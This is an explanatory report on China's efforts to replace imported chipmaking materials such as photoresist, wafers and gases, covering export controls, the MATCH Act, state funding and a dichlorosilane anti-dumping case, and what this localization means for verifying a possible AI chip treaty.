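# China's Localization of Semiconductor Materials and What It Means for Verifying an AI Treaty

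## What materials does a chip factory consume, and why might a treaty verifier watch them?

Semiconductor materials are the wafers, gases, liquids, metals and coatings that a chip factory, or fab, uses to make chips. A few of them, such as the silicon and the copper wiring, stay in the finished product. The fab applies most of the others to the wafer for a single step and then washes or pumps them away, so a running fab needs deliveries all year round.

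China is the world's second-largest market for these materials and has long imported the ones that are hardest to make, above all from Japan. As the United States and its allies have tightened export restrictions, Chinese firms and the Chinese government have been replacing these imports with domestic products, a process called materials localization. Progress has been much faster for some materials than for others. Localization mostly concerns industry and trade, but it also matters for arms control. Some researchers want governments to limit AI chip production by treaty, and one way to check compliance would be to monitor what a country's fabs buy from foreign suppliers. This monitoring would reveal less as China makes more of its materials at home.

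### One wafer through the cycle

Every chip begins on a blank silicon wafer, a thin polished disc sliced from a large crystal. The standard wafer for modern chips is 300 mm across. CSET (2021), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that wafers of this size served 99.7% of the world's capacity for chips at 45 nm and below. The fab builds the chip on the wafer in layers, and each layer takes roughly the same steps. Li's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (2023) describes them for ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines.

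The fab starts by depositing a thin film. In chemical vapor deposition, it feeds in a precursor, a chemical that reacts on the wafer and leaves a solid film. A slower variant, atomic layer deposition, builds the film one layer of atoms at a time, and the most advanced chips require it. Fabs usually deposit metals by sputtering. Argon ions strike a sputtering target, a block of very pure metal, and knock loose atoms that settle on the wafer.

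Next, a machine spins the wafer to spread a coating of photoresist, a mixture of a polymer, a solvent and compounds that react to light. The lithography machine then shines light through a photomask (also called a reticle), a quartz plate that carries the circuit pattern for that layer, and shrinks the image onto the resist. A mask is made from a mask blank, which is the same plate with its coating but no pattern. A mask lasts for many wafers, so a fab uses up masks more slowly than acid, but each mask fits only one chip design, and a new design needs a new set.

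Light makes the usual kind of resist soluble, and a liquid developer washes the exposed areas off. This leaves parts of the film bare, and the fab etches them away. Dry etching uses reactive gases, often compounds of fluorine or chlorine. Fabs use it for the finest features because it can cut straight down without cutting sideways. Wet etching uses baths of liquid chemicals and is cheaper and gentler, but it spreads in all directions. On some layers the fab also fires ions of elements such as boron or phosphorus into the silicon to change how it conducts, and these elements usually arrive as gases too. The term "electronic gases" covers the gases used for etching and for supplying these ions, along with the nitrogen and argon that a fab uses in bulk.

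Then the fab strips off the leftover resist and cleans the wafer with wet chemicals: sulfuric and hydrofluoric acid, ammonia, hydrogen peroxide and many solvents. The wafer's surface is now uneven, which would throw the next exposure out of focus. To flatten it, the fab presses the wafer against a rotating pad with a slurry of fine abrasive and mild chemicals between them. This process, called chemical mechanical planarization (CMP), uses up both the slurry and the pad.

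The cycle then repeats with another film. Li says the whole process has thousands of steps and can take more than three months. According to Fedasiuk and Torres in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a 7 nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. Each one requires a fresh coat of resist and another round of developing and cleaning.

### Process nodes and multipatterning

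The mix of materials depends on what the fab makes. Logic chips carry out instructions, and SMIC is China's main producer of them. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a handbook on a Taiwanese government website, ranks SMIC as the world's third-largest contract chipmaker, with 5.1% of the market in early 2026. YMTC makes NAND flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory that a processor reads from and writes to as it runs. Flash makers gain density by stacking films (Li mentions designs with up to 175 layers), so they rely heavily on deposition and etching, while logic makers depend more on printing fine patterns.

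Chipmakers call each manufacturing generation a process node, such as 28 nm, 14 nm, 7 nm or 5 nm. The number used to be a real dimension on the chip and is now just a label, but a smaller number still means a denser chip.

The light a fab uses mainly determines how fine a pattern it can print. Among deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, KrF machines use a wavelength of 248 nm and ArF machines use 193 nm, each named for the gases in its laser. ArF immersion machines also use 193 nm but put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm, and only ASML makes them. Each kind of light needs its own resist, so a supplier that has mastered KrF resist cannot sell it for ArF work.

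In a regular pattern of lines and gaps, the narrowest line that one exposure can print is k₁ × λ / NA. Here λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k₁ is a factor that engineers can lower with optical techniques, but never below 0.25. At that minimum, an ArF immersion machine with an NA of 1.35 can print a line of about 36 nm, or a line and its gap in about 71 nm. The tightest wiring on a 7 nm chip repeats roughly every 40 nm, so the machine cannot print it in one exposure. A standard EUV machine, with an NA of 0.33, can print a 10 nm line, so a single exposure is enough.

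A fab without EUV works around this with multipatterning. It can print every second line, then print the lines in between. Alternatively, it can print a coarse pattern once, deposit a film along the sides of the lines and etch the original lines away, leaving two thin lines for each one printed. Repeated exposures use more resist and masks, while the sidewall method uses more precursor and etch gas.

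Chinese fabs have had little choice, because the Dutch government has barred EUV exports to China since 2019. SMIC was nevertheless selling 7 nm chips by 2022. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each without EUV. They estimate that Chinese fabs spend one and a half to two times as many hours of immersion-machine time per wafer as TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, spends on its EUV machines. For SMIC's 5 nm process, they cite costs 40–50% above TSMC's and yields (the share of chips that work) as low as 20%. They are arguing for tighter export controls, and outsiders' figures for SMIC's yield are partly guesses, but it is not in doubt that SMIC's costs are higher and its yields lower than TSMC's. At a yield of 20%, a fab has to buy materials for and process five wafers to get one wafer's worth of working chips.

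### Purity and consistency

Little of the basic chemistry is secret. Hydrofluoric acid, ammonia and hydrogen peroxide are bulk industrial products, and China makes them in enormous quantities. But a fab needs electronic-grade versions, in which metal impurities come to a few parts per billion or, for the most advanced chips, parts per trillion. One part per trillion is a gram in a million tonnes. Stray atoms of iron, copper or sodium can change how a transistor switches or make it leak current, so a supplier has to keep them out of the chemical, the pipes, the drums and the tanker.

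Consistency matters as much. A fab tunes its exposure dose, baking temperatures and etching times to one resist, so every later batch has to behave like the one it tuned for. Small faults also compound over a long process. If each of 80 lithography steps leaves 99.9% of the chips intact, about 92% survive to the end, but at 99% per step, fewer than half do.

In early 2019, TSMC scrapped wafers at its Fab 14B because of a bad batch of photoresist. The supplier had treated one component abnormally, which created a foreign polymer in the resist, and TSMC discovered the fault only when the wafers' yield deviated from normal (TSMC 2019). The company expected the incident to reduce that quarter's revenue by about $550 million. Production brought forward from the next quarter and some extra demand would offset about $230 million of that, leaving a revenue forecast of $7.0–7.1 billion. Most of the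 affected revenue would be delayed rather than lost, since TSMC planned to make up the scrapped wafers the following quarter. Still, if an approved supplier can cause this much disruption at a leading chipmaker, a fab manager has good reason to be nervous about an untried Chinese resist.

For that reason fabs put each new material through qualification, a series of tests it must pass before it is used in production. Liao writes in *Inside China's Semiconductor Materials Catch-Up*, an industry newsletter, that the mere availability of a domestic material now counts for less in China, and passing a fab's tests with stable batches counts for more. An announcement that a Chinese firm has "developed" a material is therefore weak evidence that any fab uses it.

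### The market and its suppliers

The world market for semiconductor materials reached a record $73.2 billion in 2025, according to SEMI (2026), the trade association of the chip supply industry. Materials for fabs made up $45.8 billion, about 63%, and the rest went on packaging, the later stage that cuts up the wafer and encloses the chips. Mainland China accounted for $15.6 billion, or about 21%, behind Taiwan at $21.7 billion and ahead of South Korea at $11.2 billion. Chinese demand grew by 12.5%, faster than any other region's, according to the regional table in Evertiq's *Global semiconductor materials market reached a record $73.2B in 2025* (2026).

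These figures measure consumption and combine fab and packaging materials. They don't show who made the materials, so they can't be used to work out China's dependence on imports. SEMI's *Materials Market Data Subscription* (2026) splits fab materials into ten segments, but only for paying subscribers.

Chipmakers spend little on materials compared with what their chips sell for. *Taiwan at the Core* quotes a preliminary estimate of $793 billion for worldwide chip revenue in 2025. On that estimate, materials suppliers took in about nine cents for every dollar of chips sold. A fab that saves a little on resist but ruins a batch of wafers loses far more than it saved.

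Japan is the most important supplier. *Japan's Strategic Comeback in the Global Chip Race* (2025), from AMRO, which monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, puts Japanese companies' share of the world market for semiconductor materials at about half. Two of them, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, hold 53% of the market for silicon wafers, and four hold 87% of the market for photoresists. *Taiwan at the Core* reprints a Boston Consulting Group table that puts Japan's share of the value added in materials in 2022 at only 12%, behind Taiwan, South Korea and China. Value added differs from market share, and the result evidently also depends heavily on what counts as a chip material. The figures are mostly consistent for the most difficult products. According to the same handbook, four suppliers, all from Japan's resist industry, have about three-quarters of the market for high-end photoresists and nearly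 all of the market for EUV resists.

CSET's survey gives a rough idea of the other supplying countries and the relative sizes of the classes. Its market figures date from 2019 or earlier, and the totals have grown since.

| Material | Main supplying countries | World market, US$ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | 10.9 |
| Electronic gases, including precursors | United States, France, Germany, Japan | 6 |
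| Photomasks | Japan, United States, Taiwan, South Korea | 4 |
| Photoresists | Japan | 3.3 |
| CMP slurries and pads | United States, Japan | 2.5 |
| Sputtering targets | Japan, United States | 1 |
| Wet chemicals | United States, Germany, Japan | no figure |

At that time Chinese firms had less than 5% of the world market for wafers, masks, resists and CMP materials, and 11% for sputtering targets. China produced 64% of the world's silicon, 84% of its tungsten and 96% of its low-grade gallium, but it lacked the purification ability and know-how to turn raw materials like these into chip materials.

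### Deliveries as evidence

Input-based verification means inferring chip production, including production that a government is hiding, from the materials and equipment that a country obtains. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, a public map of the chip supply chain, divides a fab's inputs into tools, which last, and materials, which the fab consumes. An imported lithography machine runs for many years, but a fab needs continual deliveries of resist, gases, acids and blank wafers, in quantities that rise with output. The OECD measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the largest number of wafers it can process in that time, and each start uses one blank wafer. An undeclared fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafer starts a month would therefore need at least 20,000 blanks a month while running at capacity. If they came from Japan, the supplier would have invoices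 and Japanese customs would have records. A verifier could add up such shipments, subtract what the declared fabs plausibly use, and investigate whether the remainder might have gone to an undeclared fab.

Agreements to limit AI chips are so far only proposals. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make one of the more concrete ones in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. Their options include a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips, monitoring for the construction of new fabs, and restrictions on chipmaking equipment and on materials such as silicon wafers. They see no technical hurdle to monitoring for new fabs, but they expect that implementing controls on equipment and materials would take significant effort.

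## Why did export controls on China target chipmaking tools and largely spare materials?

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict China's access to chipmaking machines far more tightly than to materials. No Chinese fab can buy an EUV machine, but a fab that makes older chips can normally import ArF resist and blank wafers from Japan without government permission. But one US rule covers every American material that a seller knowingly ships to an advanced Chinese fab, and Congress is debating a bill, the MATCH Act, that could extend similar controls to Japanese products.

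### What the rules cover

American export controls initially targeted individual companies and one type of machine. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), a former White House export-control official's testimony to a House subcommittee, begins its account in 2018, when the Trump administration put the memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive goods under US jurisdiction. The administration added SMIC in 2020.

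In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued much broader rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A year later, its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised and lengthened the list of restricted tools. In December 2024 BIS added more tools and put many more Chinese companies on the Entity List. It has made no substantive update since, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

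McGuire describes the goal of the controls as denying China any advanced chips, which for logic means 14 or 16 nm and below. To do that, the US government bars certain advanced tools from all of China and all American tools from China's advanced fabs. It also forbids Americans to service equipment in those fabs and cuts most Chinese toolmakers off from American components.

Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list in July 2023, for cleaning, deposition, annealing, lithography, etching and inspection. The Dutch list of September 2023 covers the more advanced immersion lithography machines and some deposition tools, and in 2024 the Dutch government extended its licensing to two older models. Both countries also control the EUV pellicle, a thin membrane that keeps dust off the mask, but their lists consist overwhelmingly of machines. The Japanese and Dutch controls are also looser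 than the American ones. McGuire notes that allied companies could still sell China some DUV machines, supply parts to Chinese toolmakers and keep engineers on site at SMIC.

### Where the US rules reach materials

On the US Commerce Control List, codes that begin with 3B cover chipmaking equipment and those that begin with 3C cover materials. Most chip materials either have no entry on the list or have one that doesn't restrict ordinary sales to China.

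| Product | List entry | Licence needed for an ordinary Chinese fab? |
|---|---|---|
| EUV resists | 3C002 | Yes |
| KrF, ArF and ArF immersion resists | 3C992 | No |
| EUV mask blanks | 3B001.j | Yes |
| Phase-shift masks for ArF machines | 3B001.h | Yes, with an exemption for many memory chips |
| Polished silicon wafers, most wet chemicals | None | No |

Base's *ECCN 3C002*, an online copy of the first resist entry, gives its upper wavelength limit as "less than 193 nm". ArF light is exactly 193 nm, so the entry covers EUV resist but not the ArF resist that Chinese fabs use for their most advanced chips. Positive resists from 193 to 370 nm fall under the other entry, which Base's *ECCN 3C992* lists as subject to anti-terrorism controls only. Those controls apply to a few countries such as North Korea, but not to China.

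The mask-blank entry is equally narrow. According to *Annex A ECCN categories*, a copy of the list from the technology distributor Westcon-Comstor, it covers only blanks that have a reflective stack of molybdenum and silicon, are specially designed for EUV and meet an industry standard. It does not cover blanks for DUV masks. China has no EUV machines in production, so the strictest materials entries mostly deny it materials it cannot yet use at scale. A few high-purity gases that supply dopants, such as arsine and phosphine, also have their own entries.

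Another provision, Section 744.23 of the US regulations, restricts sales based on the buyer. It requires a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, even a drum of solvent, if the seller knows that it will help make chips at an advanced Chinese fab. If the seller doesn't know how advanced the fab is, the requirement covers only equipment, materials, software and technology listed in the electronics category. American ArF resist would then still need a licence, but ordinary sulfuric acid would not. The Bureau of Industry and Security normally presumes that it will refuse licences for sales to Chinese companies. Some companies on the Entity List fall under separate rules instead.

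This provision is wider than McGuire's summary, which mentions only tools, but it affects materials much less than its wording suggests. US jurisdiction normally covers goods from the United States, foreign goods with enough controlled American content, and certain foreign goods made with American technology. A resist that a Japanese company makes in Japan from Japanese ingredients will usually fall outside that jurisdiction. Where a foreign product outside the rule does the same job as the American one, BIS decides case by case instead of presuming refusal. This must be common for resist, since Japanese suppliers dominate that market.

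The gap in controls on materials also matters for verification. An application for an American export licence identifies the product, quantity and buyer, which is close to what a treaty verifier would want. A Japanese shipment of ArF resist to an older SMIC fab leaves an invoice and a customs entry, but no government has had to ask which fab the resist is for.

### Are materials a poor target?

McGuire argues for controlling tools because few companies make them and they are hard to copy. Five companies hold 80–85% of the world market: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Tools make up 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab. Chinese toolmakers had only 14% of their home market in 2023, and McGuire thinks a fab using only Chinese tools could probably make chips no more advanced than 90 nm.

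The case for sparing materials is partly the reverse of the case for controlling tools, and some of it is weaker than it first appears. The durability of tools, for example, only partly favors controlling them instead of materials. Blocking a machine also blocks every wafer it would have processed over the years, but the machines China already has keep working. A scanner that ASML delivered in 2021 can still print wafers today, regardless of what the Dutch government has decided since. A ban on resist could therefore shut down a fab that a ban on new tools would only keep from expanding.

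Stockpiling is not a decisive objection to controlling materials either. Metal sputtering targets keep for years, but most photoresist expires within about a year. A fab with six months' supply could run for six months at full output, or for a year at half output, and would then need a new source. Chinese buyers can also stockpile machines. The MATCH Act addresses this by allowing officials to postpone its deadline only if they report what they have done to prevent stockpiling of equipment.

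Materials are also hard to control because old and new chips use many of the same ones. An advanced processor and a cheap car chip can both use KrF resist, and both need acids and nitrogen. A countrywide ban would therefore disrupt car chip production too, and hurt the foreign companies that buy those chips. A ban on sales only to advanced fabs would avoid this but would be easy to evade. SMIC runs both old and advanced fabs and could move bottles of resist between them by van, whereas moving a lithography machine takes a specialist crew and a long recalibration.

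An effective ban on photoresist would also require Japan's cooperation. American companies dominate several kinds of chipmaking tool, but Japanese companies dominate resist, and they would take over the customers if the United States banned only American resist. By joining a ban, Japan would lose sales and risk retaliation from China, which still supplies many of the raw materials Japanese industry depends on. China can also retaliate within the chip industry, as it has with duties on Japanese dichlorosilane, a deposition gas. Fear of retaliation probably explains Japanese caution better than lost resist sales do, because those sales are small compared with the tool trade. CSET's older figures put the entire world market for photoresist at $3.3 billion, while ASML alone expects to earn about a fifth of its revenue in China this year.

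The remaining objection to a cut-off is that it would speed up localization. Fabs are wary of untried materials, which protects Japanese suppliers from Chinese competitors. A ban would force every fab in China to test Chinese resist, giving Chinese suppliers the production experience they lack. It would also end the foreign sales whose records a future treaty verifier could use.

### South Korea in 2019

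Japan has tried a mild version of such a cut-off. In July 2019 it began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials: hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide for flexible displays, and photoresist for wavelengths below 193 nm, which in practice meant EUV resist. The Japanese government said South Korea's export controls were lax, while the South Korean government saw the move as retaliation for court rulings on wartime forced labour. The resist category had the same 193 nm boundary as the American list, so the requirement never covered the ArF and KrF resists that South Korean memory makers used in bulk.

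The South Korean government responded within weeks with a plan to secure the supply of 100 materials, parts and machines, and promised 7.8 trillion won (more than $6 billion) for research over seven years. Chipmakers did not have to halt production. They built up stocks, looked for other suppliers and tested local products that they previously had little reason to buy.

South Korea quickly reduced its dependence on Japanese hydrogen fluoride. Soulbrain, a South Korean chemical company, expanded its output of the high-purity liquid, and SK Materials was mass-producing the gas by mid-2020. Hydrogen fluoride imports from Japan fell by more than four-fifths between 2018 and 2020. Progress on photoresist was much slower. Samsung could get EUV photoresist from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium, and the American company DuPont agreed to make it in South Korea, but Japan still supplied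 most of South Korea's imported photoresist when it lifted the restrictions in March 2023.

The warning about substitution was therefore right for hydrogen fluoride but mostly wrong for resist, at least over four years. Resist is harder to replace because a new supplier has to match a secret recipe that a fab has built its process around, rather than purify a known chemical. If governments wanted to control materials, advanced resist would be the best candidate and common acids the worst.

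South Korea's experience is only a rough guide to how China would fare under an embargo. Japan kept approving shipments, and South Korean companies could turn to Belgium and the United States for help. A joint embargo would cut China off from both Japanese shipments and outside help, so its fabs would probably suffer much more in the first year. But Chinese suppliers have been working on replacements for years under the threat of a ban. Sparing materials has slowed localization by letting fabs keep buying better foreign products, but it has not prevented it.

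In December 2025 a rumour spread that Japan had begun to curb photoresist exports to China. It was plausible because the two countries were in a bitter dispute over remarks on Taiwan by Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, but the Japanese government had announced no curb. A formal restriction on ArF or KrF resist would normally require a public change to Japan's rules. Companies could also ship less voluntarily, or officials could privately press them to, and either would be much harder to confirm from outside. A late delivery to one fab is weak evidence of a national policy. A sustained fall in resist exports in Japan's customs data would be better evidence, though extra orders from worried Chinese buyers could hide a curb for some months.

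### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bill about equipment, would press allied governments to adopt controls as strict as the American ones, and would have Washington impose the controls itself if those governments refused. The version introduced in the spring, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), mentioned materials once, in its minimum list of products to control across all of China. That mention covered only materials that already needed a licence for China, such as EUV resist. The House Foreign Affairs Committee removed it in its April substitute text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

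Both versions nevertheless contain a much broader clause, which would restrict exports of all "applicable items" to certain Chinese facilities. An applicable item is anything that is, or can be made, subject to US export rules, including foreign goods with any controlled American content and goods from plants that are themselves the product of controlled American technology. The facilities include advanced Chinese fabs, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC sites already under US restrictions, and Chinese toolmakers. If Japan did not adopt equivalent rules in time, the US government would have to claim jurisdiction over these goods and prohibit their export from Japan to those facilities. The bill does not mention photoresist, but on a plain reading it could cut off SMIC's advanced fabs from Japanese ArF resist.

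An administration is unlikely to use the clause that way. In a similar case, replacement lasers for lithography machines, ChinaTalk finds the text too vague to tell whether independent suppliers could still deliver them. It expects officials to enforce no more than the minimum. Resist is further from the bill's purpose than lasers are. ChinaTalk also describes the controls as nearly permanent once they become law, but under both House texts they would expire after five years.

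The bill's supporters have another way to disrupt fabs that are already running, which is to ban the servicing of their tools. ASML and Tokyo Electron engineers maintain, calibrate and repair tools inside Chinese fabs, and some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the machines would be inoperable within a year without them. ChinaTalk itself is sceptical, because most of these engineers are Chinese and could keep doing the work for a new employer. Still, a ban on servicing could have much the same quick effect as a ban on materials, without involving Japan's chemical companies. That may be one reason why materials have received little attention in the debate.

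The MATCH Act was not yet law in early December 2026. In July its backers got it into a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Beijing denounced the Act and two related bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The Dutch government called the Act's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

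On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that the sponsors needed to attach the bill to the final defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a version that gives allies 150 days to align their rules, rather than the 240 in the April text, and requires a licence for servicing instead of banning it. Days later Senator Ruben Gallego said that the bill was too broad and might slip into 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). If Congress narrows the bill, the clause on "applicable items" is an obvious candidate for removal, and removing it would eliminate most of the bill's coverage of materials.

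## How does the Chinese state finance and protect its chip-materials suppliers?

The Chinese government was funding domestic suppliers of chip materials long before the United States restricted sales to China's advanced fabs in 2022. It pays for research, buys shares in suppliers, cuts their taxes and helps them raise money on the stock market. In September 2026 it roughly doubled the cost of importing one chipmaking gas from Japan. But most of the state's chip money has gone to fabs, and its best-known targets are for chips rather than materials.

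### Research grants, tax relief and stock listings

The main research programme for chip manufacturing is known as Project 02, after its place on a list of national "major projects". From 2008 it paid companies and institutes to develop tools, processes and materials. Nata Opto-electronic received support for ArF resist, for example, and Anji Microelectronics for polishing slurry. Fabs in the programme tested the suppliers' new materials, which they would rarely do on the open market.

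Income tax relief helps suppliers only once they are profitable. Under a 2020 State Council policy, qualifying materials companies pay no corporate income tax for their first two profitable years and half the standard 25% rate for the next three. Until the end of 2030, a related customs rule also lets qualifying fabs import materials duty-free if Chinese companies can't make them or can't make them well enough. Chinese makers of resist, wafers, slurries and sputtering targets can import their own raw materials on the same terms. The exemption keeps foreign materials cheaper until the government thinks domestic products can replace them.

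Since 2017 the industry ministry has also subsidised insurance that protects the first buyers of certain new materials against faulty batches. This addresses the right problem, but a policy on a few drums of photoresist is unlikely to cover a loss like TSMC's in 2019.

Suppliers now also raise money on the stock market. Shanghai's STAR Market, which opened in 2019, lets technology companies list before they make a profit. Anji was among the first 25 companies to list there, and National Silicon Industry Group (NSIG), a wafer maker, joined in 2020. In March 2026 Andekeming, a precursor maker in Anhui province, was preparing to list there after seven rounds of private funding, according to DoNews' *材料*, a news feed on materials companies.

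### The Big Fund

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, buys shares in chip companies instead of giving them grants. Its money comes mainly from the finance ministry, state banks and state-owned companies. The fund sizes below are from a Chinese policy briefing, *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*. The fund has not published a full breakdown of its spending, so the percentages for each spending category are tallies that circulate in the Chinese press.

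| Phase | Launched | Capital, billion yuan | Share for equipment and materials combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 138.7 | About 6% |
| Second | 2019 | 204.2 | About 10% of commitments by early 2022 |
| Third | 2024 | 344 (about $48 billion) | No reliable figure |

Toolmakers and materials suppliers together received 6 percent of the first phase of China's state chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, or about 8 billion yuan. Manufacturing accounted for about two-thirds of the first phase and three-quarters of the early commitments in the second.

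The materials investments were small but well chosen. The first phase became one of NSIG's two largest shareholders, bought about 15% of Anji before it went public, and took a 39% stake in Grandit, a new producer of wet chemicals and gases. In 2021 the second phase paid 183 million yuan, about $28 million, for 18% of the Nata subsidiary that makes ArF resist.

TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) describes the third phase as moving towards advanced packaging, equipment, materials and computing chips. Two deals from this year fit that description only loosely. One was an investment in the owner of Compart, a Singapore-based maker of gas-flow parts for chipmaking tools, as 券商中国's *利好来袭，国家大基金行动曝光，涉及A股半导体大牛股* (2026) reported in August. The other was a 15% stake in the chipmaker Hua Hong's new company in Wuxi, according to Eastmoney's *国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股华虹宏力旗下公司* (2026). That company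 has $4.17 billion in registered capital, so the stake's face value is about $625 million, more than twenty times what the second phase paid for its share of Nata's resist business.

The comparison is a little unfair because a fab costs billions of dollars, far more than a resist plant. A resist maker mainly needs time on a customer's production line. The Big Fund also owns shares in fabs and can encourage them to run trials, but there is little public evidence of how often it does.

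Local governments invest alongside the Big Fund. In the Hua Hong deal, a Wuxi investment company took a 20% stake, larger than the Big Fund's. In January 2026, Zhejiang province announced a five-year programme that covers photoresists, specialty gases and high-purity sputtering targets, as well as chips at 7 to 3 nm. Zhejiang's ambitions overlap with those of Shanghai and Shenzhen, and each local government has reason to want its own supplier.

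### Targets and pressure to buy Chinese

The best-known official target was for China to make 70% of the chips it uses by 2025. The actual share that year was about 30%, according to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Press reports also mention a target of 75% by 2030, but it is unclear whether this target is official.

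Neither number measures materials. A chip that SMIC makes on a Japanese wafer with Japanese resist counts as Chinese. The *Made in China 2025* plan set a 70% goal for "key basic materials", but that goal covered materials and components for all of manufacturing, with no separate figure for the chip industry.

The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan are even vaguer. They call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs along the whole chip supply chain and list advanced materials as a separate priority, but they contain no self-sufficiency target for photoresist, wafers or gases.

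The government has gone further with purchases of equipment. It reportedly approves a fab expansion only if at least half of the new tools are Chinese (van Gerven, 2026, *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*). No comparable quota for materials is publicly known, and it would be harder to apply, because a fab can install a Chinese etching machine next to a foreign one but can't switch resists so easily. Officials can still press fabs informally to buy Chinese materials, and fabs that fear a foreign embargo need less pressure. In at least one materials market, though, fabs were still bargaining hard with their Chinese supplier in 2025.

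### The dichlorosilane case

Dichlorosilane is a flammable, toxic gas that fabs use as a source of silicon when depositing thin films. For example, it reacts with ammonia to form a layer of silicon nitride on the wafer. Makers of both logic and memory chips use it.

In December 2025 the Chinese producer Tangshan Sanfu Electronic Materials asked the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) to investigate Japanese imports of dichlorosilane gas for dumping, which means selling abroad below the normal price at home. The ministry opened the case on 7 January 2026 and published a preliminary ruling on 7 September. MOFCOM's *中华人民共和国商务部关于原产于日本的进口二氯二氢硅反倾销调查的初步裁定* (2026) requires importers to pay a deposit from 8 September, set at 80.8% of the shipment's value for gas from Denal Silane, a joint venture of Denka and Air Liquide, and 99.2% for gas from Shin-Etsu Chemical and all other Japanese companies. Xinhua's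 *商务部：初步认定原产于日本的二氯二氢硅存在倾销* (2026) gives a formula that adds value-added tax to the deposit. At the usual 13% tax rate, the importer of a Shin-Etsu shipment worth 100 yuan has to deposit about 112 yuan.

The Japanese government protested the next day. Its chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, said it would "respond appropriately" to protect Japanese companies from unfair harm, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). China's commerce ministry had issued no final ruling by early December. Wang (2026) reported in *China initiates anti-dumping probe into Japanese chemical import* that the investigation is due to end in January 2027, but the ministry can extend it by six months.

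The ministry based the high rates largely on numbers from Sanfu, the complainant. Shin-Etsu gave the ministry no data on its costs or its sales in Japan, so the ministry used Sanfu's evidence. For Denal Silane, it accepted much of the company's data on sales in Japan but took the export price from Sanfu, because Air Liquide's Chinese affiliate had not documented its resales. The Japanese suppliers are partly responsible for this, though a company might well hesitate to give its costs to the government of a country where it has a state-backed competitor.

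The finding that Japanese imports harmed the Chinese industry is also open to question. The ministry's data show Chinese producers growing quickly:

| | 2022 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese demand, tonnes | 333 | 446 | 245 |
| Chinese output, tonnes | 19 | 140 | 74 |
| Imports from Japan, tonnes | 265 | 293 | 146 |
| Japan's share of the market | 80% | 66% | 60% |
| Price of Japanese gas, yuan per kg | 323 | 223 | 220 |

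Sanfu lost money throughout, and the ministry blamed falling Japanese prices. Customers had told Sanfu to cut its price in line with Japanese prices or lose the order. But Sanfu had also built a very large plant. Eastmoney's *反倾销措施落地！多家A股公司手握这一化工品产能* (2026) puts its capacity at 500 tonnes a year, which is more than all of China used in 2024. The ministry's figures imply that Sanfu used only about 15–25% of that capacity in 2024. Even with half the Chinese market, it would have left more than half of the plant idle.

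Sanfu's gas was also cheaper than the Japanese gas in every year of the investigation, yet fabs kept buying most of their supply from Japan. (Eastmoney's article prints the ministry's index numbers for Sanfu's prices as if they were yuan, which makes the gap look bigger than outsiders can know it to be.) Shin-Etsu and Air Liquide argued that their gas was purer, more reliable and used in advanced chips. The ministry rejected this argument because they had submitted no proof and several customers bought from both countries. But it defined the product as dichlorosilane more than 99% pure, and fabs need far purer gas. This definition would treat Chinese and Japanese gas as the same product even if a fab used the Chinese gas for an undemanding film and the Japanese gas for a critical one.

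The case is consistent with the idea that the Chinese government taxes an imported chip material only when it expects to manage without it. Sanfu had spare capacity, and two other Chinese companies, Jinhong Gas and Heyuan Gas, were starting up plants. There is no similar duty on Japanese ArF resist, where a shortage would hurt much more. But the law explains part of this pattern, because an anti-dumping case requires a domestic industry that can claim harm. The ministry could hardly have brought one for a material that no Chinese company makes.

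The duty also carries little risk for China. At the ministry's prices, all the Japanese dichlorosilane sold in China in 2024 was worth about 65 million yuan, or $9 million. A fab that really needs the Japanese gas can afford to pay double, although Stan (2026), in *China hits Japanese chip chemical with 99.2% duty*, calls the rate close to prohibitive. The government therefore did not need to be very sure that Chinese gas was good enough.

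Politics probably affected the timing. Sanfu applied a month after Prime Minister Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan, and the ministry opened the case a day after it restricted exports of dual-use goods to Japan. Jiji Press' *China Imposes Antidumping Measure on Chip Material from Japan* describes the duty as part of a wider pressure campaign. That campaign could explain why the government acted against Japan in 2026, and the idle plant in Tangshan made this gas a convenient choice.

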